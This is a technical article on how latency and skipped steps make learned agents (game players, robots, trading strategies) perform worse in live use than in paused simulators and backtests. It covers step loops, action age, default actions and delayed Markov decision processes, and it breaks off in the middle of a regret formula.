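# When the World Does Not Wait: Latency and Skipped Steps Between Simulated Tests and Live Use of Learned Agents

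## How a simulator steps an agent, and what that assumes

A learned agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action with a trained model, and carries the action out. Such agents play video games, steer robot arms and place orders on financial markets. Developers usually test them in simulation first, because a crash there breaks nothing and simulated time can run much faster than real time. Most simulators pause the simulated world while the agent computes its next action, but markets, moving robots and running games keep changing during that time. The same agent can therefore act too late in live use, or miss moments at which it acted in the test, and this alone can make its live results worse than its test results.

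Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, such as a game, a room or a market. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is a trained model. Time in the environment advances in steps. In each step, the environment receives an action and moves to its next state. A simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment. A backtest is a test of a trading strategy on recorded or synthetic market data.

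### The step loop

Researchers commonly connect agents to simulators through Gymnasium, an open-source library that continues OpenAI's earlier Gym. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, the beginner's guide to the library, introduces it with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to move left and right to keep a pole upright. Without its details, the program looks like this:

```
1  observation = env.reset()
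2  while the episode is running:
3      action = policy(observation)             # the environment waits here
4      observation, reward = env.step(action)   # the environment moves one step
```

The environment waits during line 3. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes `step` as the only mechanism that moves the simulation forward, and line 3 does not call it. The pole therefore leans at the same angle when line 4 runs, whether the policy is a tiny network that answers in a microsecond or a large model that needs a minute. A physical pole would keep moving while the policy computed, and would fall well before the minute was up.

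The Farama Foundation's guide lists moving a robot, pressing a button on a game controller and making a trading decision as examples of a step. The loop is the same in each case, so the wait on line 3 also applies to robots and markets.

### The paused-environment assumption

The loop rests on one assumption: the action takes effect in the same state that the agent observed. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give this a precise form. Let s be the current state, s′ the next state and a an action. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses a after observing s, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ under a. In what they call turn-based interaction, with a finite set of actions, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

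P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The same state s appears in both factors, so the environment applies each action in the state for which the policy chose it. The environment pauses while the agent chooses, and the agent pauses until it receives a new observation.

In real-time interaction the environment keeps moving while the agent chooses. Ramstedt and Pal study the case in which choosing takes exactly one step. The environment moves from s to s′ under an action a that the agent settled on earlier; meanwhile the policy works out the next action, a′:

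P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

The policy still chooses a′ based on s, but a′ now takes effect in s′. If a pedestrian stepped into the road between s and s′, the policy chose a′ without that information.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction to one step. In its protocol, the environment advances at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has acted. At each interval it applies the action the agent has submitted or, if there is none, a fallback, also called the default action, which is typically to do nothing. A slow agent is at a disadvantage because its action is based on an older observation by the time it takes effect, and because the environment applies the fallback during the steps in between.

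Researchers disagree about where the assumption comes from. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, calls it the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption" and attributes it to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Ramstedt and Pal attribute it to the way people use that model. They prove that a Markov decision process can describe their one-step version of real-time interaction exactly, provided that its state also includes the action already under way. On that view, the assumption arises when researchers leave that action out of the state and build simulators that can only advance through `step`.

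Pausing can also be deliberate, since it keeps the computer's speed from affecting the result. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots in laboratories, uses a reference simulator whose physics advances while the robot moves or explicitly waits, and pauses while the model computes. The benchmark records computing time separately. A score from the paused simulator covers stability in simulated time but not responsiveness in real time, which the benchmark treats as a separate measurement.

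### When the pause does no harm

In some environments, such as chess and Go without a clock, the assumption is true because nothing changes until the agent acts. With a clock, the board still stays the same while the agent thinks, but the agent's remaining time runs down. Muppidi and colleagues built versions of Go and of Hex, another board game, in which each simulated line of play that the agent searches takes one unit off its remaining time, so a long search on one move leaves less time for the rest.

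To see how much a video game depends on timely action, one can stop playing and watch what happens. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a script that did nothing for 60 seconds in each of 120 browser games. In a third of the games, such as the box-pushing puzzle *Trichromat*, nothing happened. In another third, such as *Tiny Truck Racing*, the world kept moving but the idle player lost only time. In the remaining 40, the idle player lost health, a life or the whole attempt. In the shooter *Praxis Fighter X*, for example, a ship that does not dodge lasts only seconds. Pausing the game while an agent chooses its action therefore changes nothing essential in the puzzle but removes most of the shooter's difficulty.

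The pause also does little harm when the environment changes much more slowly than the agent computes. Software documentation rarely states this condition, but EtaCtrl's *Time Management and Control Flow* does. EtaCtrl is a Python framework for running control algorithms on simulated processes, such as the heating of a tank, and it inherits Gymnasium's loop. According to the document, the agent's computation time must be "significantly shorter" than the sampling time, the interval between one observation and the next, or the results no longer correspond to real-time behaviour. The document gives the condition as met when the software answers in microseconds to milliseconds and the physical process needs a new command only every second or more. The temperature of a tank hardly changes in a millisecond, so the agent's action takes effect in nearly the same state that the agent observed.

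The EtaCtrl developers also supply a short piece of code that delays every action by a fixed number of steps, which can represent a slow valve or motor. They say it does not compensate for a slow agent. The code changes which action the environment applies at each step, but the environment still waits on line 3 for as long as the agent needs.

A time step a thousand times longer than the decision, as in the tank example, leaves plenty of room, but one about thirteen times longer may not. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small model to play a scene from the shooter *Doom*, which advances one tick every 28.6 milliseconds. The model's median decision took 2.14 milliseconds, and nine in ten took less than 16 milliseconds. A common way to estimate the effect of latency is to round decision time up to whole ticks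 and count how many pass without a new action. That method gives an estimate of zero here, because nearly every decision fits inside one tick.

Shin and colleagues directly measured the effect of waiting for a model. They had a scripted player, which reads the exact positions of the enemies, play the game twice in real time. The first time, the script acted at once. The second time, it sent a request to the trained model's server, waited for the answer, discarded it, and then acted on its own rules. Because those rules were the same both times, any difference in the results comes from the waiting. On a Windows computer, waiting lowered hit accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points across three studies. On a Linux computer that missed fewer than one tick in a thousand, it had no measurable effect.

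The same model on the same game therefore met the condition on one machine and failed it on the other. The wait included communication with the server and irregular timing on the host computer, which the model's median speed does not include. A developer relying on the assumption has to time the whole path on the machine that will run the agent, including the occasional slow decision. This matters most for systems whose computing time is within about an order of magnitude of their control interval. Large language models are usually far too slow to meet the condition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report a median of 6.1 seconds per call for GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting, which is long enough to lose the ship in *Praxis Fighter X* before the first answer arrives.

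### The same pause in a trading backtest

Backtests have their own version of line 3. LEAN, the open-source engine behind the algorithmic trading platform QuantConnect, is a useful example because its developers designed it to handle time carefully. Simpler backtesting programs load the whole price history at once, but QuantConnect's *Algorithm Engine* describes LEAN as streaming past data to the strategy in fast-forward, one piece at a time, as a live feed would. Each piece, called a slice, holds all the data for one moment, and the engine passes it to a function in the trader's code. According to QuantConnect's *Live Trading*, strategies should generally move from backtest to live use without code changes.

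That holds for code that finishes before the next slice is due. QuantConnect's *Event Handlers* explains what happens otherwise. In a backtest the following slices queue up, and the strategy receives every one of them. In live trading the strategy receives the most recent slice once it has finished, and never receives those that went by in the meantime. The page works through a strategy that trades cryptocurrency on one-second data and needs 3.5 seconds to process each slice, starting at midnight:

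| Market data covering | In the backtest | In live trading |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:01 | received | received at 12:00:01 |
| 12:00:01 to 12:00:02 | received | never received |
| 12:00:02 to 12:00:03 | received | never received |
| 12:00:03 to 12:00:04 | received | received at 12:00:04.5 |

At that pace the strategy makes 60 decisions per minute of market time in the backtest and about 17 live. The live decisions are also late. The slice that arrives at 12:00:04.5 ends at about 12:00:04, and the strategy finishes processing it at 12:00:08, so any resulting order is based on prices about four seconds old. The backtest has no such delay. LEAN reproduces the order in which data arrives, but its clock does not advance during the 3.5 seconds of computing. As QuantConnect's *Timeslices* explains, the strategy's clock always equals the point up to which the engine has released data.

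By default, LEAN also allows a strategy up to ten minutes to process each slice, which is 600 times the length of a one-second slice. A strategy could therefore be far too slow for live use and show no sign of it in the backtest.

Traders run into this. In *behavior of ondata processing computationally intensive calculation*, a thread on QuantConnect's forum, Pranava asked what would happen if the code took longer than a minute on one-minute data. Alexandre Catarino replied for the company that code running from 10:00 to 10:03 would miss the data from 10:01 and 10:02. Late data can also cause missed orders, even when the code is fast enough. Santa24, another forum user, had a strategy that traded five minutes after the market opened. It always placed its orders in the backtest but sometimes skipped them live because the price data it checked for had not yet arrived.

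A strategy that works live can also fail in simulation. QuantConnect's *Reconciliation* describes a strategy with three overnight jobs, at 2, 3 and 4 in the morning, each of which takes eight minutes. In live trading, they run on time. In a backtest on ordinary US trading hours, the engine has no data overnight, and simulated time does not pass between data points, so all three jobs start at 9:31, when the first bar of the day arrives. Together they exceed the ten-minute limit, and the backtest stops.

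### Other reasons a live result can differ

Live results can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to timing. One is overfitting, since a developer who tries many strategies on the same past data and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), the best of 1,000 strategies run on pure noise looked, at the median, about five times as strong on the data used to pick it as on fresh data. Another is look-ahead bias, in which the test lets the strategy use information that was not available when the decision was made. The simulator may also model the world wrongly, so that a real part slips or jams where its simulated copy did not. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking for this by replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware.

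A developer could fix all of these and still have the pause. The replay check can help expose it, because a recorded sequence of commands needs no computing while it runs. If the simulator and hardware respond alike to the replay, but the robot still overshoots when the policy chooses the commands, late actions are a likely cause. When the environment is itself software, a developer can test the effect of the pause more directly by running the same game with the clock paused during each model call and again with it running, then comparing the scores. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built this test into their set of games.

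## The path of one decision, from observation to effect

Running the same game with and without pausing for each decision shows whether timing lowers an agent's score. Explaining why requires tracing a single decision from the observation to the action's effect. Delay builds up at several stages, and the model's computation is only one of them.

### Where the time goes

A robot's decision begins when a camera captures an image and passes it to a computer. If the model runs on another machine, the image travels there over a network and may queue behind other requests. The model computes an action and sends it back, but the action may have to wait because many systems accept new commands only at fixed times. The motors then need time to respond, which is the actuation delay. *PhyAI* (2026) treats the total latency as a sum of such delays and points out that the observation and actuation delays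 remain even when the model gets faster.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured several stages on a physical robot. It ran a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot moved its joints back and forth in a regular rhythm while its camera also filmed a clock on a display. By comparing the displayed time, the camera's time stamps and the rhythm of commands and movements, the team could separate the delays:

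| Stage | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| From taking the image to the camera's time stamp | 17.7 ms |
| From the time stamp to the image's arrival in the computer | 32.8 ms |
| Model computation | 61.6 ms |
| From the command to the robot's motion | 15.3 ms |

These delays add up to 127.4 milliseconds, before any network transfer or queueing, and the model accounts for just under half. Wu and colleagues then made the model 2.8 times faster, cutting its time to 22.0 milliseconds, but the total fell only to 87.8 milliseconds, 1.45 times faster than before. The joint sensors have a separate delay of 26.4 milliseconds, so the newest image the computer has is about 24 milliseconds older than its newest joint reading.

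For agents built on large language models, computation usually dominates, because one decision can take several model calls. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, estimate the time for a decision as

T ≈ N · (t_model + t_tool + t_net)

where N is the number of calls and the three terms are the model, tool and network time of each call. An agent that inspects an image, calls a measuring tool and then checks its plan pays for each of these rounds while the world moves on.

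### Latency and action age

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, separate two quantities that people often treat as one:

latency: L = t_response − t_observation

action age: A = t_application − t_observation

Here t_observation is the time of the observation, t_response is when the agent's answer arrives, and t_application is when the action takes effect. The difference A − L is the time between the answer's arrival and the action taking effect. The meaning of "latency" varies between fields. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines it as the whole time from sensor measurement to effect, which is close to action age here. A reader comparing two published latencies has to check where each measurement stops.

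The waiting time follows a simple rule when a system accepts actions only at steps of length Δ and the agent observes at the start of a step:

A = Δ · ⌈L / Δ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) also round delays up to whole steps in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*. With steps of 100 milliseconds, answers after 20 and 90 milliseconds both take effect at 100 milliseconds, while an answer after 110 milliseconds takes effect at 200. Making a model faster may therefore leave the delay unchanged or shorten it by a whole step.

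The programmer also affects action age by choosing when the agent observes. *TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-fingered robot that takes a motor command every millisecond. Suppose the policy makes a new decision only every 10 milliseconds and the software repeats each command in between. If the agent observes at the start of each interval, the policy has 10 milliseconds to compute, and the action is 10 milliseconds old when it takes effect. If the agent observes one millisecond before the end, the action is only one millisecond old, but the policy has only one millisecond to compute.

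Many robot models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from one computation. All the actions rely on the same observation, which is one step older at each action than at the one before. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the observation's average age as L + (H − 1)/2 steps, where L is the latency in steps and H is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk. With 50-millisecond steps, a latency of two steps and five actions carried out per chunk, the average age is four steps, or 200 milliseconds, which is twice the latency.

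### A fatal turn in Snake

Pan and colleagues give a trace from Snake that shows how these quantities can affect play. Snake is a game in their benchmark for agents that play in real time. The player steers a snake around a grid, and the snake moves one cell per tick, which lasts 667 milliseconds. Some cells hold decoys, false food that kills the snake. At tick 201 the agent chose to turn left, which was safe from the snake's position on the board the agent had observed. The times below assume that the agent observed the board exactly at that tick.

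| Time since observation | Game tick | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 201 | The agent receives the board. A left turn is safe. |
| 667 ms | 202 | No answer has arrived, so the snake keeps moving down. |
| 824 ms | between ticks | The answer arrives: turn left. |
| 1,334 ms | 203 | The snake turns left from its new position and hits a decoy. |

The latency is 824 milliseconds, but the action age is 1,334 milliseconds because the game did not apply the finished answer until the next tick, 510 milliseconds later. If the answer had arrived 157 milliseconds sooner, the game would have applied it at tick 202 and the snake would have survived. In a paused game, the same choice would have been safe however long the computation took.

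Three things went wrong in those 1.3 seconds. The game applied the action in a state that had changed since the observation, the agent did not consider the board at tick 202 when choosing, and the game filled that tick with a command the agent had not chosen for it. Each can happen without the others.

### An action applied to a changed state

Whether an action's age makes it wrong depends on how much the relevant part of the world changes during that time. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers through screenshots, calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid on the screen when it takes effect.

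Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested an agent that had to click a balloon drifting across a screen. When the agent aimed at the balloon's original position, it hit in all 100 trials when the balloon moved at one or two pixels per second and in none at four. In another task, a trading signal reversed two seconds after it appeared. The agent answered before the deadline, but the correct action had changed by then, so its success rate fell from 100% with the screen paused to zero with the screen running.

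Two failures with the same latency can also need different fixes. Chen and Wang recorded two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, each with 400 milliseconds between observation and click. In one run, the notification was still there when the agent committed to the click, after which the agent could no longer change the action, but it vanished before the click arrived, so faster delivery would have helped. In the other, the notification had vanished before the agent committed, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a fresher screenshot.

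Delay can degrade an agent's control even when it skips no steps. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that choose an action every 100 milliseconds. They moved smoothly when the delay from sensor to action was about 40 milliseconds, including 5 for the model to run. When the researchers raised the model's running time to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and performed much worse, although the total delay would still be about 95 milliseconds, within the interval.

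### Observations that the agent never uses

Most computer-use agents take a screenshot, compute, act, wait a fixed time and take the next screenshot. Su and colleagues put the average gap between observing and acting at 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A message that appears and disappears within that gap is in none of the agent's screenshots, so a faster click would not help.

The harm from a missed observation depends on whether the next one contains the same information. In Snake, the newest board shows the whole situation, so an agent that misses one board can recover with the next if the snake is still alive. A trading strategy that adds up the volume traded in each slice of data cannot recover this way, because its total will always leave out the slices it missed.

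Agents can also observe too early. Su and colleagues found that the fixed wait after each action ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts. An agent that waits too briefly may capture a half-loaded page, and one that waits too long sits idle while brief messages appear and disappear.

### What fills a skipped step

Doing nothing is only one possible default action. Dong and colleagues observe that researchers rarely specify what a robot does while its model computes.

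**Repeating the last command** keeps motion smooth and works as long as the command still suits the situation, such as when a car is on a straight road. In the games of Pan and colleagues, Mario keeps running under the last command and collides with an enemy while the agent is still choosing. In a running game, the player hits a barrier 0.48 seconds after the observation because the jump comes too late. Repeating a command is a physical risk for TriFinger because its commands are torques, so the robot keeps pushing. Its software therefore limits torque and speed.

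Pausing during a delay works well for a robot arm above a table where nothing else moves. *Homeward* (2026) tested a delay of 0.25 seconds on robot policies that use its method for handling changed camera views. When the robot held its pose during the delay, success rates changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When it kept moving and the policy received observations 0.25 seconds old, success fell by 38 to 70 points, because the policy planned from a position the robot had already left and repeated movements it had already made. Other objects can still move while the robot pauses, and Wen and colleagues found that pauses disrupt tasks that need continuous motion. Some robots cannot pause at all. Wüthrich and colleagues note that a falling humanoid robot cannot stop in mid-air to wait for its next command.

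Waiting in a game means sending no new input, which is different from holding the last button down. The test program in *Realtime-Bench* (2026) inserts a wait when a model's answer ends without a valid action. This is harmless when the model can still act later, but the model can fail some tasks by waiting too long, such as securing a ticket before a countdown ends.

A trading strategy that is too slow usually places no order. If the trader holds nothing and has no orders in the market, the most the trader can lose is an opportunity. But a trader who holds a falling asset keeps losing money. An earlier limit order, which offers to buy or sell at a fixed price or better, also stays in the market and can execute at a price the strategy would no longer accept.

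Some systems stop instead. When a new action is late, TriFinger's software can either repeat the previous one or shut the robot down with an error, and its motor board cuts the motors if messages stop arriving. Cutting the motors is a sensible precaution for three fingers fixed to a frame, but it would make a walking robot collapse.

A better default is an action that the agent planned earlier for this step. The agent of Wikman and colleagues sends a sequence of future actions with each decision, and a buffer beside the machine plays the next one if nothing newer arrives. Each further step without a new decision makes the action one step older, and eventually the buffer can only repeat its last entry. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), a robot benchmark, reports the number of steps per 1,000 at which the robot's queue of planned actions was empty while the model was still computing.

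### Clearing a backlog or dropping it

When observations arrive faster than the agent can process them, it can work through them in order or skip to the newest. Let Δ be the interval between observations and C the longer time the agent needs for each. If the agent processes every observation in order, the answer to observation number n, counting from zero, has the age

C + n · (C − Δ)

The second term grows without limit. The QuantConnect strategy described earlier needed 3.5 seconds to process each one-second slice of data. If it processed every slice live, the delay would be 3.5 seconds for the first slice and 153.5 seconds for the slice that arrived a minute later.

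If the agent always takes the newest observation, the answer's age stays between C and C + Δ, here between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, but the agent misses some observations. Wikman and colleagues measured the effect of missing observations on simulated walking bodies by training their agent to use only every eighth observation and fill the gaps with stored actions. Under delays that imitate a queue, the average return (total reward per run) fell negligibly for a two-legged walker, from 4,562 to 4,519, but fell from 5,806 to 1,315 for a simulated humanoid.

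One compromise is to keep the skipped observations without making a decision on each one. Su and colleagues describe AOI, a method that samples screen images between an agent's steps and attaches them to the next scheduled observation. The agent then has a record of the brief message but still learns of the message late.

Dropping a computation under way is riskier than dropping old observations. In Chen and Wang's balloon task, at two pixels per second, the agent's original click always hit. When the software restarted the model as soon as the balloon had moved six pixels, every trial failed, because the second computation took so long that its answer was also out of date. Restarting worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

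### Why rare long delays matter

A model that usually answers in time can still be too late for some decisions. Pan and colleagues report the median latency and the 95th percentile, the time within which 19 of 20 answers arrive. In Snake, decision-model-preview has a median of 0.53 seconds, which fits within a tick of 0.667 seconds, but its 95th percentile is 6.54 seconds, nearly ten ticks. Clef 27B has a slightly slower median of 0.58 seconds but a 95th percentile of 0.63, so nearly all its answers arrive in time. Clef scored 22.71 out of 100 in Snake, and decision-model-preview scored 0.12. Part of that gap may come from differences in the quality of the models' choices.

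Over a long run of decisions, a rare delay becomes likely. If one decision in twenty is late and delays are independent, a game of 50 decisions has a 92% chance of containing at least one late decision. In Snake, one late decision can end the game. Real delays are often not independent. Wikman and colleagues found in their own network measurements that long delays tend to follow long delays, for example because a connection is congested. Late decisions then come in clusters, so some runs have none while others go without control for several steps in a row, long enough to exhaust a buffer.

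Variation also makes a moderate delay harder to handle. An agent that knows its action will take effect exactly two steps later can aim for where things will be by then. If the action may arrive after one step or after four, no single choice fits both. Developers can remove this uncertainty by holding every action until a fixed delay has passed. Wikman and colleagues point out that the agent then knows when its action will take effect, but every action is as late as the slowest one. For MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed playing Mario, Pan and colleagues report a median delay of 0.88 seconds and a 95th percentile of 13.64 seconds. Covering 19 out of 20 of its answers would mean delaying every jump by 13.64 seconds.

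## What delay costs even the best possible policy

Better engineering, such as a faster camera or a more sensible default action, can remove some of the harm that late actions do. Other harm would remain even for a policy that made the best possible use of everything it knew. To separate these two kinds of harm, researchers start from the Markov decision process.

### The decision problem while the clock runs

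A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each starting state, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards. If the process has no end, researchers usually multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, to keep this sum finite. Because of the Markov property, the best policy needs only the current state, not the history, to choose an action.

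This no longer holds if the environment moves while the agent chooses. Suppose two cars have the same position and speed, but one is carrying out a braking command and the other a command to accelerate. One step later they will be in different places, so a policy choosing the next command needs to know which command is under way. In the one-step case that Ramstedt and Pal study, state and action change together, so the Markov property holds for the pair (s, a) but not for s alone.

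Ramstedt and Pal use this to convert the real-time problem into an ordinary one. They build a second environment whose state is the pair (s, a). When the agent chooses a new action b, this environment applies the old action a and stores b for the next step. The agent receives the reward r(s, a), and the transition probabilities are

p̃(s′, a′ | s, a, b) = p(s′ | s, a) if a′ = b, and 0 otherwise

Their theorem is that an agent taking turns with the second environment behaves exactly as it would in real time with the first. The probability of moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′) is the sum of π(b | s, a) · p̃(s′, a′ | s, a, b) over all b. Every term is zero except the one with b = a′, which leaves p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a), the same probability as in real-time interaction. A simulator that pauses for the agent can therefore reproduce a one-step delay faithfully if each call to `step` applies the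 action from the previous call.

The second environment is identical to a Markov decision process with a constant one-step delay, a model researchers had already developed for slow sensors and motors. Ramstedt and Pal also prove a converse, that turn-based games such as chess fit into the real-time framework if the state includes a marker for whose turn it is.

### Longer delays and larger states

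With a delay of d steps, the agent at time t knows only the state from d steps ago and the actions since then. Together they form the augmented state:

x_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, a_{t−d+1}, …, a_{t−1})

Late observations and late-acting actions pose the same mathematical problem. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007), in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, call the two delays "two sides of the same coin". A system whose camera lags by two steps and whose motor lags by one poses the same problem as a system with only a three-step observation delay. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed that a process with constant or random delays can be reduced to an undelayed one that differs only in the size of its state space. An optimal policy for the undelayed process is also optimal for the delayed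 one.

The augmented state makes the problem solvable by ordinary methods, but the agent still does not know what has happened since its last observation. From x_t it can work out a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible current state. The best policy chooses the action with the highest expected return under that belief. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) adds the condition that the reward has to arrive as late as the observation, because an agent that saw its rewards at once could infer something about the current state from them.

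With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps, there are |S| · |A|^d augmented states. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 of them at a delay of one step, about 102,000 at five steps and about 107 billion at fifteen. Walsh and colleagues proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when converting the delayed problem into an ordinary one. They also proved that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard in general, so no method can solve every case in reasonable time unless P = NP. Deterministic environments with finitely many states are an exception, because the agent can replay its recent actions from the last observation and calculate its exact current state.

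The growth also caused problems in practice. Walsh and colleagues could not plan in the augmented state space at delays above five steps. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) tested a small maze and ran out of memory for their table of augmented states once the delay exceeded fifteen steps. A neural network needs no such table, since each extra step of delay adds only one action to its input. It still has to learn what the pending actions will do, however. When Derman and colleagues trained networks with the pending actions as input to balance a pole on a cart whose masses changed randomly, the networks did moderately well at delays of up to 15 steps and failed at 25. In eight Atari games with a delay of 25 steps, networks with this input did no better than networks that ignored the delay.

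Even one step of delay can slow an ordinary algorithm's learning. Ramstedt and Pal tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the return from each action in each state. In a turn-based environment, a single transition contains both an action's reward and its effect on the next state. In the real-time version, the chosen action only becomes the action under way at the next step, so it changes neither the current reward nor the next state of the original environment. The critic therefore needs two updates to learn what it would otherwise learn from one. On simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, SAC earned lower returns in the real-time version than in the turn-based one.

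Part of that drop was unavoidable under delay, and part came from failing to learn the best policy. Ramstedt and Pal's real-time actor-critic earned higher returns under the same one-step delay, so at least some of the drop was avoidable. To measure the unavoidable part alone, one needs an environment simple enough that one can calculate the best policy exactly.

### A bit that flips

Suppose the environment is a single bit that flips at each step with probability p (a number here, not the transition function). At each step the agent guesses the bit's current value and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The guesses don't affect the bit, and the agent learns each reward only when the corresponding observation arrives.

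If the agent sees the current bit, it earns 1 every time. If its observation is d steps old, it has to guess. Let q_d be the probability that the bit still has the value the agent observed. At each step, either the bit had that value and did not flip, or it had the other value and flipped back:

q_{d+1} = q_d · (1 − p) + (1 − q_d) · p

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q_{d+1} − ½ = (1 − 2p) · (q_d − ½), so each step multiplies the agent's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2p. Since q_0 = 1,

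q_d = ½ · (1 + (1 − 2p)^d)

If this is below ½, the agent should name the opposite of what it saw. The best match rate is therefore

½ · (1 + |1 − 2p|^d)

No training method or larger model can beat this rate, because the agent has not received the information it would need to do so. Derman and colleagues published an equivalent example with two states and a switching probability between 0.5 and 1. They obtained the same expression divided by 1 − γ, which converts the average reward per step into a discounted return.

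When computation takes several steps, the match rate falls both because the observation is already old when the action takes effect and because it keeps aging until the next action replaces it. Suppose the agent needs three steps to compute and starts again only when it has finished. Each action takes effect three steps after its observation and stays in force for three steps, during which the observation is three, four and five steps old. At p = 0.1, the match rates at those ages are 0.756, 0.705 and 0.664, which average 0.708. The table gives the best possible match rates for five flip probabilities.

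| Flip probability | Current observation | One step old | Three steps old, new action every step | Three steps to compute, each action held for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

At p = 1 the bit changes at every step, yet an old observation does no harm, because the agent can count the steps since then and work out the current bit exactly. At p = 0.5 the bit changes half as often, but a delay of a single step reduces the agent to guessing. Old observations hurt performance when the world changes unpredictably. A robot reaching for an object on a steady conveyor belt can aim ahead, but one reaching for a toy in a child's hand cannot know where the hand will go.

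In the last column, where p = 1, holding each action for three steps loses a third of the reward even though the agent knows exactly what the bit will do. One action cannot match a bit that changes twice while the action is held. An agent that could output an action chunk with a separate guess for each of the three steps would match the bit every time. At p = 0.9, such chunks would raise the match rate from 0.572 to 0.708, but at p = 0.1 they would bring no gain, because the best guess is the same for all three steps.

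Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proved for constant delays in general that as the delay grows, the highest return any policy can reach either falls or stays the same. Intuitively, an agent with fresher observations can always set them aside for a few steps and act as if it had the longer delay. The first and last rows of the table show cases where the loss is zero. Liotet also showed that a longer delay narrows the gap in return between the worst and best policies, so the agent's choices matter less.

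*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) connects this unavoidable loss to what a trained robot policy can reach. It analyses Q-learning, a method that learns the expected return of each action, for policies that output chunks of k actions and see observations d steps old. The loss compared with the best chunking policy without delay is at most

ω / (1 − γ^(k−d))

Here ω measures how much worse an ideal policy of the same kind, called an oracle, performs because of the delay. If the environment is predictable enough for ω to be zero, Q-learning can match the undelayed optimum. Otherwise the bound can be loose. For example, with γ = 0.99, chunks of ten actions and a delay of three steps, the formula multiplies ω by almost 15.

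### Regret from learning, inaction and delay

The two kinds of loss in the table, from old observations and from held actions, appear as separate terms in a general result. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, measure an agent by its regret, the reward it has missed compared with the best policy acting at every step without delay. In their model, the environment follows a fixed default behaviour whenever the agent has no action ready. They prove that the regret over a period of length T is a sum of three terms:

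regret(T) = learning + inaction + delay

Let Δ be the average length of a step, I the average time between the agent's own actions, and C the time it needs to compute one. In the worst case, and up to constant factors, the terms grow at least as fast as these expressions:

| Term | Where it comes from | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | trying out actions before knowing which are good | √(T / I) |
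| Inaction | the default behaviour at skipped steps | T/Δ − T/I |
| Delay | actions that rest on old observations | (T / I) · (1 − q^⌈C/Δ⌉), averaged over the computing times |

The second expression is a simplified form of the one Riemer and colleagues give. T/Δ is the number of steps and T/I the number of decisions, so their difference is the number of skipped steps. In the third expression, q measures how predictable the environment is. Each state and action has a most likely next state, and q is the lowest probability of that next state across all states and actions. In a deterministic environment, q = 1 and the delay term is zero for any computing time. For the flipping bit with p = 0.1, q is 0.9, and a delay of three steps gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The exact loss in the table is slightly smaller, 0.244, because the bit sometimes flips back.

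The learning term grows with the square root of T, so the average learning regret per second shrinks towards zero as the agent trains. The inaction term grows in proportion to T, so its average per second stays the same however long training lasts.

This is a serious problem for an agent that computes sequentially, meaning that it observes, computes, acts and only then observes again. Its time between actions cannot be shorter than its computing time, so I = C at best. The worst-case inaction regret per second is then proportional to

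1/Δ − 1/C

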